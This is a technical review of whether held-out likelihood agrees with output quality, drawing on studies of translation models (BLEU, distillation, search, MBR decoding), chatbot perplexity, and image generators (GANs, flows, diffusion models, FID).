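Across all five translation directions, likelihood and BLEU give the same ranking for 15 of 17 within-family pairs. In the two exceptions, the BLEU scores differ by only 0.13 and 0.05 points. The paper reports one score per model and does not estimate how much scores vary between training runs, but differences that small are almost certainly noise.

The evidence is more limited than the paper's wording suggests. The paper says that likelihood ranks the autoregressive models perfectly on all five tasks, but the TED task has only one Transformer and the Romanian tasks have two each. It also says that the likelihood and quality rankings of the two Gaussian models agree on four of five datasets, but the team trained both sizes in only four translation directions, and the rankings agree in three.

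A bigger problem is that each pair compares a smaller model with a larger one of the same design. The larger model has the better BLEU score in 16 of the 17 pairs, so the number of layers or parameters predicts the better model slightly more often than likelihood does. Likelihood may well be more informative than size, but these pairs can't show that.

Comparing checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved at different points in training, keeps model size fixed. On English to German, the Pearson correlation between log-likelihood and BLEU across checkpoints was 0.926 for Transformer-base, 0.831 for Gauss-base and 0.678 for Flow-base. With distillation, all three correlations turned strongly negative. The positive correlations are better evidence that the two scores move together within a family, and they suggest that the link is weakest for flow models. Still, nearly everything about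 a model improves early in training, so a run that includes early checkpoints will show a high correlation even if likelihood doesn't help in choosing among the last few. The paper gives no separate figure for late checkpoints.

The study's February 2020 preprint also reports a test on unfamiliar text. Lee and colleagues took the German-to-English models trained on WMT'14, a set of news commentary and parliamentary proceedings, and tested them on the TED talks. They also did the reverse. Models trained on TED talks did much worse on WMT'14, and again the model with the best likelihood did not translate best. Flow-base had the best likelihood, at −2.62, but scored 12.56 on BLEU, against 18.50 for Transformer-small, whose likelihood was −2.79.

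The results in the other direction look suspicious. On the TED talks, Transformer-small and Transformer-big have BLEU scores of 29.15 and 33.16, the same as on the WMT'14 test set, and their likelihoods are nearly unchanged too. Two models are very unlikely to match their scores to two decimal places on a different test set, so the Transformer rows may be a copying error. The version published in November 2020 omits this experiment. Its main results for models trained on the original data are the same as in the preprint.

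### How far to trust the likelihoods

Shu and colleagues' version of the Gaussian model includes the log-probability of the translation's length in its likelihood bound, but Lee and colleagues took the true length as given. A rough calculation shows how much omitting this term could inflate the latent variable models' scores. Averages as small as −1.23 must be per token, presumably in nats. The length predictor chooses among 61 possible differences in length between source and translation. Guessing uniformly would lose log 61 = 4.1 nats per sentence, or 0.16 per token for a 25-token sentence. Narrowing the choice to ten equally likely lengths would reduce the loss to 0.09 per token.

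Flow-base leads Transformer-big by 0.12 on English to German, so most of that lead could come from its access to the length. Its leads over the best Transformer in the other directions range from 0.13 to 0.27. The well-known finding that flow models are better density estimators than the best Transformers is therefore less secure than it looks. But Transformer-small trails even Gauss-base in likelihood by 0.26 on English to German, more than blind guessing of the length could explain, and it translates almost 9 BLEU points better. Likelihood and BLEU therefore still disagree across families after correcting for length, even if Flow-base no longer ranks first.

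On German, the Gaussian models have likelihoods close to those of the Transformers, but on Romanian they drop to between −2.32 and −2.44, while the Transformers stay between −1.63 and −1.84. Part of that drop might be estimation error, because importance sampling tends to understate the likelihoods of latent variable models. If so, some of the apparent agreement between families is also due to that error, since Transformers and Gaussian models agree on all 8 Romanian pairs but on only 6 of 13 German ones.

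Lee and colleagues also used BLEU on a separate set of sentences to decide when to stop training, how much dropout to apply and how to schedule the learning rate. Their likelihoods therefore come from models tuned for BLEU. Tuning for likelihood would have raised some of these likelihoods, perhaps by different amounts in different model families.

### Possible causes of the gap

The paper does not establish the cause of the disagreement. It suggests that the latent variable models may be bad at finding a good translation even when they give it a high probability, or that the disagreement may come from picking tokens independently or from training on a likelihood bound.

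Ma and colleagues' experiments with FlowSeq indicate how much of the problem is poor search. On English to German, their base model scored 18.55 BLEU when it produced one translation from the most probable z. When they generated 15 candidates with different lengths and values of z, and kept the one with the highest likelihood as estimated by FlowSeq itself, the score rose to 20.20. Using a Transformer to choose raised it to 20.81, or 21.15 with 30 candidates. A Transformer translating on its own scored 27.16. So a wider search, even with a Transformer choosing, closed less than a third of the gap, and the candidates probably seldom included a really good translation.

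The Transformer was also better at choosing among 15 candidate translations in all four WMT directions, by 0.5 to 1.1 points. Flow-base's likelihoods did not predict this result. They were measured on a test set that contains only human translations, so a model can score well on it and still rank its own candidates poorly.

### Human ratings of a chatbot

At about the same time, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) at Google found a strong link between likelihood and quality within the autoregressive family, using human judges instead of BLEU. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, they trained several versions of a chatbot called Meena on 40 billion words of social media conversation. The versions differed in size, length of training and architecture, with some using the standard Transformer and others the Evolved Transformer, a variant found by automated search. Some also learned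 from another model's probabilities.

Crowd workers judged whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. The second question was necessary because a bot that answered every question with "I don't know" and everything else with "ok" made sense 70% of the time. The chatbot's score, called SSA, is the average of the percentage of replies that made sense and the percentage that were specific. In one test, the versions replied to 1,477 fixed openings, and in another, workers held 100 free conversations with each version.

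Perplexity explained 93% of the variance in SSA in the free conversations and 94% with the fixed openings (Pearson correlations of about −0.96 and −0.97). The study improves on the translation experiment by using human judges and by varying architecture as well as size. The relation was nearly linear, but Adiwardana and colleagues warn that it might not continue at lower perplexities.

All versions used the same decoding procedure, which drew 20 replies at random and kept the most probable. Using the same procedure matters because better decoding and a filter raised the best version's SSA from 72% to 79% without changing the trained model. SSA also varied between repeated evaluations of a single version, with a standard deviation of one or two percentage points. The correlation therefore shows that perplexity separates good versions from bad ones, but it is weaker evidence that perplexity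 can rank two versions that are nearly equal.

### Larger models and learned metrics

Most later translation studies cover a single model family, and they suggest that even within a family, held-out likelihood and translation quality agree only under some conditions. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation*, Ghorbani, Firat and colleagues (2021) trained Transformers with up to about 3 billion parameters on 2.2 billion sentence pairs in English and German. They scored the translations with BLEU and with BLEURT, a neural network trained to imitate human ratings.

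The answer depended on which side of the test set people had written first. If the references were original German and the English sources were translations of them, BLEU rose steadily as cross-entropy L fell, following the curve

BLEU = c × L^(−p)

where c and p are positive constants. If the English came first and the German references were translations, larger models still achieved lower cross-entropy, but past a certain point their BLEU scores got worse. BLEURT showed the same split, so the way BLEU counts matching words is not to blame. Translated text tends to be simpler and less varied than original text, and the larger models had little left to learn about it: a model 2.5 times the size of the baseline had already removed nearly all the avoidable loss on these test sets, against 11 times for original text.

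Ghorbani and colleagues also found an offset within the autoregressive family. At equal cross-entropy, Transformers with extra layers in the encoder, which reads the source, translated better than those with extra layers in the decoder, which writes the translation. But adding decoder layers lowered cross-entropy more effectively, so choosing by likelihood would lead a developer to add decoder layers, the less useful change. The team used beam-search settings tuned for one baseline model and could not say whether the offset came from the search or from the models.

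In *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models*, Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues (2024) trained a 3-billion-parameter T5, an autoregressive Transformer, on general text and then on translation. They measured cross-entropy, BLEU and COMET, another neural measure of translation quality. When the general text was half English and half French, more of it improved all three measures on English-to-French translation. When it was all English and the translation data were limited, cross-entropy on the translation task kept improving while BLEU and COMET fluctuated or fell. On English-to-German translation, cross-entropy and BLEU moved together whatever the general text was. Cross-entropy and translation quality scores can therefore diverge even among models that share a family, an architecture and a task.

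Likelihood can also fail to predict translation quality when models are trained with different objectives. *On the Learning of Non-Autoregressive Transformers* (2022) takes a single non-autoregressive translation model and continues its training in two ways. Training for likelihood raised the log-likelihood and lowered BLEU, while a method that combined a different objective with distillation lowered the log-likelihood and raised BLEU.

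No one seems to have repeated Lee and colleagues' comparison across families with newer translation models or with COMET. The closest study in form is *Translation Entropy* (2025), which ranks public translation models by BLEU, COMET and its own entropy measure, but not by held-out likelihood. Repeating the comparison with COMET could easily change the order of the flow and Gaussian models, which are often within a point or two of each other on BLEU, but would be much less likely to put either ahead of a Transformer that leads by 10 BLEU points.

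## How decoding and distillation change translation quality without raising likelihood

Held-out likelihood depends on how a model spreads probability over all possible translations, whereas BLEU scores only the translation the decoder outputs. A developer can therefore get better translations without better likelihood, either by changing the decoder, which leaves likelihood unchanged, or by training the model to concentrate probability on fewer translations, which usually lowers likelihood.

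### Two correct translations

*Fully Non-autoregressive Neural Machine Translation* (Gu and Kong, 2021) gives a toy example in which a source sentence has two equally good translations, AB and BA, and each makes up half of the data. An autoregressive model can learn this distribution exactly, but a model that picks each token independently can at best give a quarter of its probability to each of AB, BA, AA and BB.

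A third model also picks tokens independently but has learned to produce almost nothing except AB. It gives A a probability of 0.99 in the first position and B 0.99 in the second.

| Model | AB | BA | AA or BB | Average log-likelihood per sentence | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.69 | always correct |
| Independent, both translations | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | −1.39 | wrong half the time |
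| Independent, mostly AB | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 0.02 | −4.62 | always correct |

The third model has by far the worst likelihood because half of the test translations are BA, but its most probable output is always a correct translation. (BLEU would still penalise it when the only reference was BA, though a human judge wouldn't.)

No amount of training would bring the second model's likelihood up to the first's. *On the Learning of Non-Autoregressive Transformers* proves that if a model picks tokens independently, its KL divergence from the data is at least

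C = Σ H(yᵢ | x) − H(y | x)

which is the entropy of the separate positions added together, minus the entropy of the whole translation. In the toy example each position has one bit of entropy and so does the whole translation, so C is one bit, or 0.69 nats. That is exactly the gap between the first two rows. The paper estimates C at 2.50 bits for WMT'14 English to German, where the independent model scored 15.3 BLEU points below an autoregressive one. On a synthetic dataset with a C of 0.92 bits, the difference was only 0.35 points.

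Lee and colleagues' latent variable models aren't subject to this limit, because of their hidden variables, although their decoding can still produce mixtures.

### Distillation

Distillation trains a student model on an autoregressive teacher's translations, which moves the student towards the third row of the table. *Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation* (2017) gives the example of "Thank you", which can be "Danke schön" or "Vielen Dank" in German. Human translators use both, but a trained teacher consistently produces one.

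Zhou, Gu and Neubig (2019), in *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Non-autoregressive Machine Translation*, illustrated this by training models to translate English into German, French and Spanish without specifying the target language. The autoregressive model generally wrote each sentence in one language, while the parallel model mixed languages within sentences. Training the parallel model on the autoregressive model's output made it much more likely to use one language per sentence. Keeping only one translation of each training sentence, in a randomly chosen language, also helped, but less. The autoregressive model's output was apparently more systematic than a random selection, and so easier to learn.

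Lee and colleagues applied distillation to all their translation models. These are some of the results for English to German, where Transformer-base was the teacher:

| Model | BLEU, human data | BLEU, distilled data | Log-likelihood, human data | Log-likelihood, distilled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer-base | 28.18 | 27.86 | −1.44 | −2.19 |
| Gauss-base | 15.74 | 24.54 | −1.51 | −2.44 |
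| Gauss-large | 17.33 | 25.53 | −1.47 | −2.24 |
| Flow-base | 18.57 | 21.82 | −1.23 | −2.05 |

The test set consists of human translations in every column. Distillation lowered the likelihood of all 30 models across the five translation directions, but raised the BLEU score of all 19 latent variable models. In the two WMT'14 directions, the Gaussian models gained 7 to 9 BLEU points while their perplexity more than doubled, and the flow models gained 3 to 4 points. Distillation had little effect on the BLEU scores of the Transformers, which can already produce tokens that all belong to the same translation.

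Distillation also reversed the positive correlations that Lee and colleagues had found between likelihood and BLEU across checkpoints on English to German:

| Model | Human data | Distilled data |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer-base | 0.926 | −0.758 |
| Gauss-base | 0.831 | −0.897 |
| Flow-base | 0.678 | −0.873 |

The likely reason is that the student gradually shifts probability from human translators' wordings to the teacher's, so its translations improve while the human references become less probable. Given these correlations, stopping training at the checkpoint with the best held-out likelihood would tend to produce one of the worst translation models.

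Distillation makes likelihood a worse predictor of BLEU among fully trained models as well as among checkpoints. Among fully trained models, likelihood and BLEU gave the same ranking for 15 of 17 within-family pairs on human data, but for only about half of them after distillation. So even within a family, likelihood is a good guide to quality only if the test data come from the distribution that the models were trained to match.

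*On the Learning of Non-Autoregressive Transformers* compares eight ways of training a parallel model on WMT'14 and finds that measuring likelihood on simplified translations like those in training isn't enough to solve this problem. The variant with the lowest loss on its own simplified targets (0.78) scored 18.56 BLEU, while another with a loss of 0.83 scored 22.76. The first variant's targets were easier but further from real translations. When the team added a term for how closely the targets matched several human translations, the combined score correlated with BLEU at 0.99 in magnitude. They chose the weight of that term to maximise the correlation, but it stayed above 0.8 over a wide range of weights.

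The teacher's translations were also closer than the original human translations to ten extra human references per sentence, with an average sentence-level BLEU of about 35 compared with about 32. The teacher tends to produce common wording where a human translator may choose something unusual. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *How Does Distilled Data Complexity Impact the Quality and Confidence*, found that the smaller variety of words and the simpler word order in distilled data both help parallel models translate.

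Distillation alone doesn't make parallel models translate as well as Transformers. In Gu and Kong's English-to-German experiments, it raised a plain parallel model from 11.40 to 19.50 BLEU, while the autoregressive teacher scored 27.48. Adding hidden variables and a training loss that tolerates shifts in word position raised the parallel model to 27.49. The large BLEU gap between families in Lee and colleagues' study therefore isn't inherent to generating tokens in parallel.

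### Revising a draft

Iterative refinement, in which a latent variable model revises its own draft, changes the output without retraining the model, so held-out likelihood stays the same. On English-to-German translation, one round raised the distilled Gauss-base from 23.15 to 24.54 BLEU, and four rounds raised it to 24.94. Flow-base rose from 21.57 to 21.82 after one round and then stopped improving.

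Four rounds of refinement, which is a kind of search, raised Gauss-base's likelihood bound for its output on the TED talks from −1.11 to −0.89, and BLEU rose from 22.88 to 24.69. Both changes were much smaller for Flow-base. Lee and colleagues suspect that the search in flow models often ends at hidden variables that don't correspond to real translations, but their evidence is a visualisation of a single sentence.

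The preprint also examined diversity, using English sentences that each had ten German references. Each model produced ten translations per sentence, and a higher BLEU score between them meant they were more alike. Distillation made the latent variable models' translations better but less varied. Refinement did the same for the Gaussian models, but for the flow models it reduced variety with little improvement in quality. The human references were both good and varied. Likelihood penalises a model that gives too little probability to alternative wordings, while BLEU doesn't penalise a system for always choosing the same wording.

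### The most probable translation is often empty

If refinement helps by finding more probable translations, one might expect the most probable translation to be the best. Stahlberg and Byrne tested this with an exact search in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (2019). Adding a token can only lower a translation's probability, so once the search has found a complete translation, it can discard any partial translation that is already less probable. Starting from the beam search result lets it discard most of the possibilities early.

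They searched for the most probable translation of each of 2,169 English sentences under a German Transformer:

| Search | BLEU | Most probable translation missed | Empty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam of 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the model's most probable translation was empty. Beam search gave good translations partly because it failed to find the most probable output. For a larger Transformer, the most probable translation was empty for 25.8% of sentences.

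An empty translation can be the model's most probable output even when its probability is very low. Suppose the model gives the end-of-sentence token a probability of 1 in 10,000 at the start. A good 20-token translation with an average probability of 0.6 per token has a total probability of 0.6²⁰, or about 1 in 27,000. The empty translation is more probable because the model spreads the rest of its probability over the many ways to write a sentence. Held-out likelihood barely reflects this fault, since moving that 1 in 10,000 to real translations would improve the log-likelihood by only about 0.0001 nats per sentence.

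Stahlberg and Byrne saw the empty translations as a serious fault in the model. When they limited the exact search to translations the same length as the reference, BLEU was 37.9, slightly above the 37.0 of ordinary beam search on the same sentences. Length was therefore much of the problem, although the reference length isn't normally available during translation.

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, argue that even a perfect model can have a bad most probable output. For example, a scientific paper might have 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, while a small share of the training examples contain one of ten bad texts instead. A model that learns this distribution exactly will rank a bad text first unless that share is below 8 in 10³⁰. If the share is one in a trillion, exact search will always return a bad text, even though random sampling almost never will. The researchers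 also searched for the most probable responses of the 7-billion-parameter language model LLaMA and found that they were empty for 70.7% of prompts. For two versions trained to follow instructions, the most probable response was empty for 16% and 7.7% of prompts.

### Sampling and minimum Bayes risk

In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) drew 1,000 random translations of each sentence to examine the model's whole distribution. On news translation between English and German, the distinct translations they drew covered only 7% to 9% of the probability on average. For more than half of the sentences, none of the 1,000 samples matched the beam search output. The most probable translation is therefore a poor summary of what such a model has learned, because nearly all the probability belongs to other translations.

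On held-out training data, the samples also matched human translations fairly well in length, vocabulary and word order, and usually better than beam search did. One would expect this of a model trained for likelihood. A single sample is still a risky translation, because it can include unlikely words.

*Minimum Bayes risk decoding* (MBR) uses many samples to choose one. It draws S translations y₁ to y_S and picks the candidate h with the highest average similarity to them:

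(1/S) Σ u(yₛ, h)

where u is a score such as BLEU, with the samples acting as references. Suppose a model gives the empty translation a probability of 0.05 and each of 25 good translations 0.038. Searching for the most probable output returns the empty one. But if any two good translations have a similarity of 0.6, and none resembles the empty one, then each good translation has an expected score of 0.038 + 0.912 × 0.6 = 0.59, against 0.05 for the empty one.

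Eikema and Aziz tried this with 30 samples, using METEOR, another measure of overlap with a reference. These are their averages on the test sets:

| Decoding | English and German | English with Nepali or Sinhala |
|---|---|---|
| One random sample | 23.6 | 21.8 |
| Beam search | 37.1 | 24.3 |
| MBR | 34.4 | 26.0 |
| Best of the 30 samples, chosen using the reference | 38.3 | 28.9 |

The rows within each column use the same trained models, so their held-out likelihoods are identical. MBR beat beam search only on the language pairs with little training data, and it had an advantage there because it chose translations using METEOR, which was also the evaluation metric. The last row shows that the samples included good translations, though it isn't a usable method.

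### Decoding in language-model translators

Beam search still works well when large language models are used for translation. *Beyond Decoder-only* (2025) found that a beam of five consistently produced better translations than sampling, though more slowly. Widening the beam eventually makes translations worse, according to *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026), and *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) reports that commercial systems typically use a width of 4 to 10. Chatbots have largely abandoned beam search, as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) notes, because it suits tasks where the input mostly determines the output.

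Sampling works better when the choice among samples is based on something other than probability. In *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs*, Wu, Lei and Monz (2025) used a separate quality-estimation model to choose the best of ten samples from a 7-billion-parameter translator. This beat beam search on COMET. The top system in the 2024 WMT competition drew 100 samples per prompt from a 70-billion-parameter model, which is too slow for many uses.

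Wu and colleagues then collected 16 translations of each of about 2,000 English sentences, scored them with the quality-estimation model, and trained the translator to increase the correlation between its log-likelihoods and those scores. After this training, beam search did about as well as choosing the best of 100 samples had before. On 200 English-to-Chinese translations, human judges preferred the new version in 106 cases and the old one in 32.

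That experiment used the probability of candidate translations, whereas held-out likelihood is the probability of human ones. Increasing the size of the translation models from 7 to 13 billion parameters generally improved their translations, but Wu and colleagues found that it made almost no difference to how well the probabilities ranked translations by human-judged quality.

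## Image generators: likelihood against the look of samples

Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) showed in *A note on the evaluation of generative models* that an image generator's held-out likelihood need not agree at all with the look of its samples. One might expect the two to agree better for images than for translations, because image generators draw samples at random, and random samples reflect the model's whole distribution, as held-out likelihood does. Translation systems usually search for one probable output instead.

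### Noise and lookup tables

Let Q be a good image model and let N produce pure noise. Theis and colleagues considered a mixture M that uses N 99% of the time:

M(x) = 0.01 Q(x) + 0.99 N(x)

log M(x) ≥ log(0.01 Q(x)) = log Q(x) − log 100

The mixture's samples are almost all worthless, but its log-likelihood is at most log 100, or 4.6 nats, below that of the good model. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 values, so the difference is at most 0.0015 nats per value. Image researchers usually report bits per dimension, the negative log-likelihood in bits divided by the number of values (lower is better). In that unit the difference is at most about 0.002, too small to matter in scores reported to two decimals.

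A lookup table has the opposite fault. It stores the training images and outputs one at random, with imperceptible noise added. Its samples look perfect, but it gives unseen images almost no probability. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of one brightness level on the scale from 0 to 255, and a new photograph typically differs from the closest stored one by 20 levels per value. The log-likelihood is then about −20² ÷ 2 = −200 nats per value, or nearly 290 bits per dimension, compared with 8 bits for a model that treats every brightness level as equally likely.

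If the lookup table replaces the noise in the mixture, the samples look real 99% of the time and the log-likelihood still drops by at most 4.6 nats. A model with almost any likelihood can therefore produce either good or bad samples.

Nobody would build these models in practice, so they show only what is possible. Theis and colleagues mention a 2013 study by Gerhard and colleagues in which models with higher likelihood produced image patches that fooled more people. But the patches were small, and all the models were trained to maximize likelihood. Theis and colleagues suggest that the correlation might disappear among models with different training objectives.

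### How much carries over to text

A sentence has far fewer parts to spread the loss over. For a 30-token translation, 4.6 nats is 0.15 per token, more than the 0.09 between Transformer-base and Transformer-big in Lee and colleagues' English-to-German results. Mixing 99% noise into Transformer-big would lower its per-token log-likelihood from −1.35 to about −1.50, which is worse than Transformer-base's −1.44. The fault would therefore show up in that comparison, but the mixture would still rank above Transformer-small (−1.77), which translates reasonably well. The fault is harder to detect in longer texts, because the loss in a 1,000-token article is only 0.005 nats per token.

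The noise also does less damage in text because of how people use text models. It would not affect beam search. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the noise gives each first word a probability of about 0.00003, while a word to which Transformer-big assigns a probability of 0.5 still has a probability of 0.005. The noise would ruin random sampling, but only without a prompt. If the good model gives the first token of a user's prompt a probability of 1 in 20, that token is 1,600 times as probable under the good model as under the noise. This changes the odds from 99 to 1 in favour of the noise to about 16 to 1 against it, and further tokens soon make the noise irrelevant. Theis and colleagues make the same point about filling in missing parts of an image.

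The lookup table also matters little in translation, because a stored sentence is seldom a translation of a new one. It matters more in open-ended writing, where a model could produce fluent text by repeating its training data.

The very small likelihood penalty for a fault that affects an output as a whole does carry over. A model that makes a separate mistake at every token loses likelihood at every token, but one that occasionally produces an entirely bad text loses it only once per text.

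### One network, two training objectives

To find out whether real models behave like this, two teams trained the same network for likelihood and for realistic samples. For realistic samples, they used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator turns random noise into images, a second network learns to tell them from real ones, and the generator learns to make that harder. Most GAN generators have no computable likelihood, so both teams used a Real NVP, a normalizing flow for images whose invertible layers give an exact likelihood. They trained it adversarially as a Wasserstein GAN (WGAN), in which the second network instead estimates a distance between the generated and real distributions.

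In *Comparison of Maximum Likelihood and GAN-based training of Real NVPs*, Danihelka, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues (2017) trained models on 32 by 32 images of celebrity faces. Likelihood training gave 4.27 bits per dimension on unseen faces. WGAN training produced more coherent faces, especially with a shallow network, but its likelihood was worse than the 8 bits per dimension of uniform guessing. All 19,867 validation faces had low probability under WGAN training, so the poor likelihood wasn't caused by a few odd images.

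The WGAN-trained network assigned its own samples an average of −1.12 bits per dimension, which is possible because a probability density can exceed 1. It had concentrated nearly all its probability in a region with almost no volume. A real photograph just outside that region has almost no probability, even if the difference is invisible. The network can therefore have a very poor likelihood and still produce samples that look quite good.

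Grover, Dhar and Ermon (2017), in *Flow-GAN*, also tried adding the two objectives together. They measured samples with the Inception score, which uses an image classifier and is higher when the classifier is confident about each image and the images cover many classes. These are their results on CIFAR-10:

| Training objective | Bits per dimension | Inception score |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 3.54 | 2.92 |
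| Adversarial | 8.53 | 5.76 |
| Both | 4.21 | 3.90 |

On CIFAR-10, likelihood and sample score rank the three models in opposite orders, although the models have the same architecture and define probability in the same way. This conflict does not occur on every dataset, since combined training was best on both measures on handwritten digits. Its log-likelihood was 3,343 nats against 3,335 for likelihood training, and its sample score was 9.37 against 9.24 for adversarial training.

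Likelihood and sample scores agreed better among models trained with the same objective. Grover and colleagues found that sample scores gradually rose during likelihood training, but that likelihood generally got worse during adversarial training as the samples improved. Danihelka and colleagues trained networks of three depths for likelihood, and a separately trained critic ranked them correctly by estimating how far each one's samples were from real faces.

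Likelihood training and adversarial training penalise different mistakes. Likelihood training heavily penalises a model for giving a real image almost no probability, so a model that can't fit the data exactly spreads its probability widely, including over images that look wrong. Adversarial training lets a model leave out some kinds of image if the ones it produces are convincing. However, the sample scores are open to doubt, because Grover and colleagues found that a simple mixture of Gaussian distributions could beat adversarially trained models on both likelihood and sample quality.

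### How diffusion models weight noise levels

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images at many noise levels. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Researchers train the network to predict the noise in a corrupted image, and they must decide how much errors at each level count. Kingma and Gao (2023), in *Understanding Diffusion Objectives as the ELBO with Simple Data Augmentation*, showed that all the common training losses have the form

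loss = ½ ∫ w(s) E‖predicted noise − true noise‖² ds

where s is the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio and w(s) is the weight. If w(s) is 1 everywhere, minimising the loss maximises the ELBO, the likelihood bound. A popular alternative has the weight sech(s/2), which is 1 when signal and noise are equally strong. At s = 10 the noise is smaller than one brightness level, and the weight is only 0.013. This loss largely ignores details that nobody can see.

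Likelihood depends heavily on details that people can't see. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, split the 3.75 bits per dimension of their best-looking CIFAR-10 model into two parts. The first 1.78 bits described the image to within an average error of 0.95 on the scale from 0 to 255, and the other 1.97 bits, more than half of the total, described the remaining differences, which are too small for people to see.

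They measured sample quality with the *Fréchet Inception Distance* (FID), now the most widely used score for image generators. A network called Inception, trained to recognise objects, turns each real and generated image into a list of features. FID compares the means μ and covariances Σ of the two sets of features:

FID = ‖μ_real − μ_gen‖² + Tr(Σ_real + Σ_gen − 2(Σ_real Σ_gen)^(1/2))

Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the means and covariances of image features in real and generated samples. With a single feature, it is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. Lower is better for both FID and bits per dimension. When Ho and colleagues trained a diffusion model on the true likelihood bound, it reached 3.70 bits per dimension and an FID of 13.51. A simpler loss that gave less weight to low noise levels produced a slightly worse bound, 3.75,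 but a much better FID, 3.17. Gated PixelCNN, an autoregressive model in the same comparison, had the best likelihood of the three, 3.03, but the worst FID, 65.93.

Song, Murray and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models*, changed the weighting for four diffusion models. They used two networks, one deeper than the other, and two ways of adding noise, called VP and subVP. On CIFAR-10 they found:

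| Model | Bits per dimension, original weighting | FID | Bits per dimension, likelihood weighting | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, VP | 3.16 | 3.98 | 2.95 | 6.03 |
| Deep, VP | 3.13 | 3.09 | 2.93 | 5.34 |
| Baseline, subVP | 2.99 | 3.20 | 2.94 | 5.58 |
| Deep, subVP | 2.96 | 2.86 | 2.90 | 5.40 |

For each weighting, the model with the better likelihood also has the better FID in five of the six pairs. When the two models have different weightings, the one with the better likelihood has the worse FID in all 16 pairs.

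The pattern is less clear on ImageNet photographs reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. Models trained with likelihood weighting again always had the worse FID, but likelihood and FID also gave opposite rankings for all six pairs of models trained with the original weighting. Those four models were very close, though, differing by at most 0.04 bits per dimension and about half an FID point.

Likelihood weighting worsens FID partly because of what it emphasises and partly because it makes the training loss very noisy. The models in the table used a sampling technique to reduce this noise. Without this technique, the deep VP model had an FID of 7.88 instead of 5.34. Song and colleagues say that samples from the two weightings had no obvious difference in visual quality.

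### Problems with FID

If FID nearly doubles and nobody can see the difference, FID may be a poor measure of how the samples look. FID also depends on the choice of real images. Ho and colleagues' best model had an FID of 3.17 against the training images, the usual comparison, but 5.24 against the test images. That difference is about as large as the effect of the weighting in Song and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results. A lookup table of the training images would also get an almost perfect FID against them, although held-out likelihood would immediately reveal the copying.

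In *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, Lee and Pak (2026) found that the effect of the reference images remains significant with a newer feature network or a different distance. The features are also a problem, because a network trained to recognise objects learns to disregard texture and sharpness, which people notice (*Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions*, 2026). FID also reduces the features to a mean and a covariance, as if they followed a Gaussian distribution, which they often don't.

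These faults can change how models rank. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (2026) shows a case in which BigGAN gets a better FID than a newer model whose samples look more varied. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) cites a study in which diffusion models of faces ranked lower by FID than by human judgment. In *One-Step Offline Distillation of Diffusion-based Models via Koopman Modeling* (2025), 30 people compared collages from a new model and an established one, and found it hard to see a meaningful difference despite the gap in FID.

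The evidence that likelihood weighting worsens FID is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes images look worse. The evidence for a conflict between likelihood and adversarial training doesn't depend on FID, since Danihelka and colleagues saw the difference in the generated faces.

### Models that do well on both

If likelihood depends mostly on low noise levels and visible quality on high ones, a model could do well on both by using a different network for each range of noise. Esfandiari, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Likelihood–Quality Trade-off in Diffusion Models by Merging Pretrained Experts*, combined two pretrained models this way without further training. They used EDM, a diffusion model known for good samples, while the image was still very noisy, then switched to VDM, a model trained for likelihood.

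| Model | CIFAR-10, bits per dimension | CIFAR-10, FID | ImageNet 32 × 32, bits per dimension | ImageNet 32 × 32, FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDM | 3.21 | 2.02 | 4.04 | 7.38 |
| VDM | 2.64 | 9.37 | 3.72 | 9.85 |
| Merged | 2.63 | 2.01 | 3.72 | 6.58 |

The merged model matched or beat both originals on every measure. Esfandiari and colleagues also varied the switching point on CIFAR-10. Using VDM for only the lowest noise levels improved likelihood from 3.21 to 2.63 bits, while FID hardly changed. Using it for more of the process then raised FID from 2.01 to 7.73, while likelihood stayed between 2.62 and 2.64 bits.

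Changes to training have given mixed results. *Likelihood Matching for Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that its likelihood-based objective improved both likelihood and FID compared with ordinary diffusion training. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) reports that better likelihood often came with slightly worse FID, though the samples were visually indistinguishable.

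Normalizing flows have also improved. According to *Image Generation Models* (2026), researchers lost interest in them around 2021, when diffusion models and Transformers were producing better images. *Normalizing Flows are Capable Generative Models* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) revived them with TarFlow, a flow built from Transformer layers. TarFlow was the first model to get below 3 bits per dimension on 64 by 64 ImageNet photographs, and its images were comparable to those of diffusion models.

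These two results required different training noise. For likelihood, Zhai and colleagues followed the usual practice of adding uniform noise no wider than one brightness level. For good samples, they added Gaussian noise about 25 times as large, removed it after generation, and used guidance, which pushes samples towards the requested class. Likelihoods from a model trained with the larger noise are for noisy images, so they aren't readily comparable with ordinary image likelihoods. TarFlow shows that one architecture can excel at both tasks, but it doesn't show that the model with the best likelihood has the best samples.

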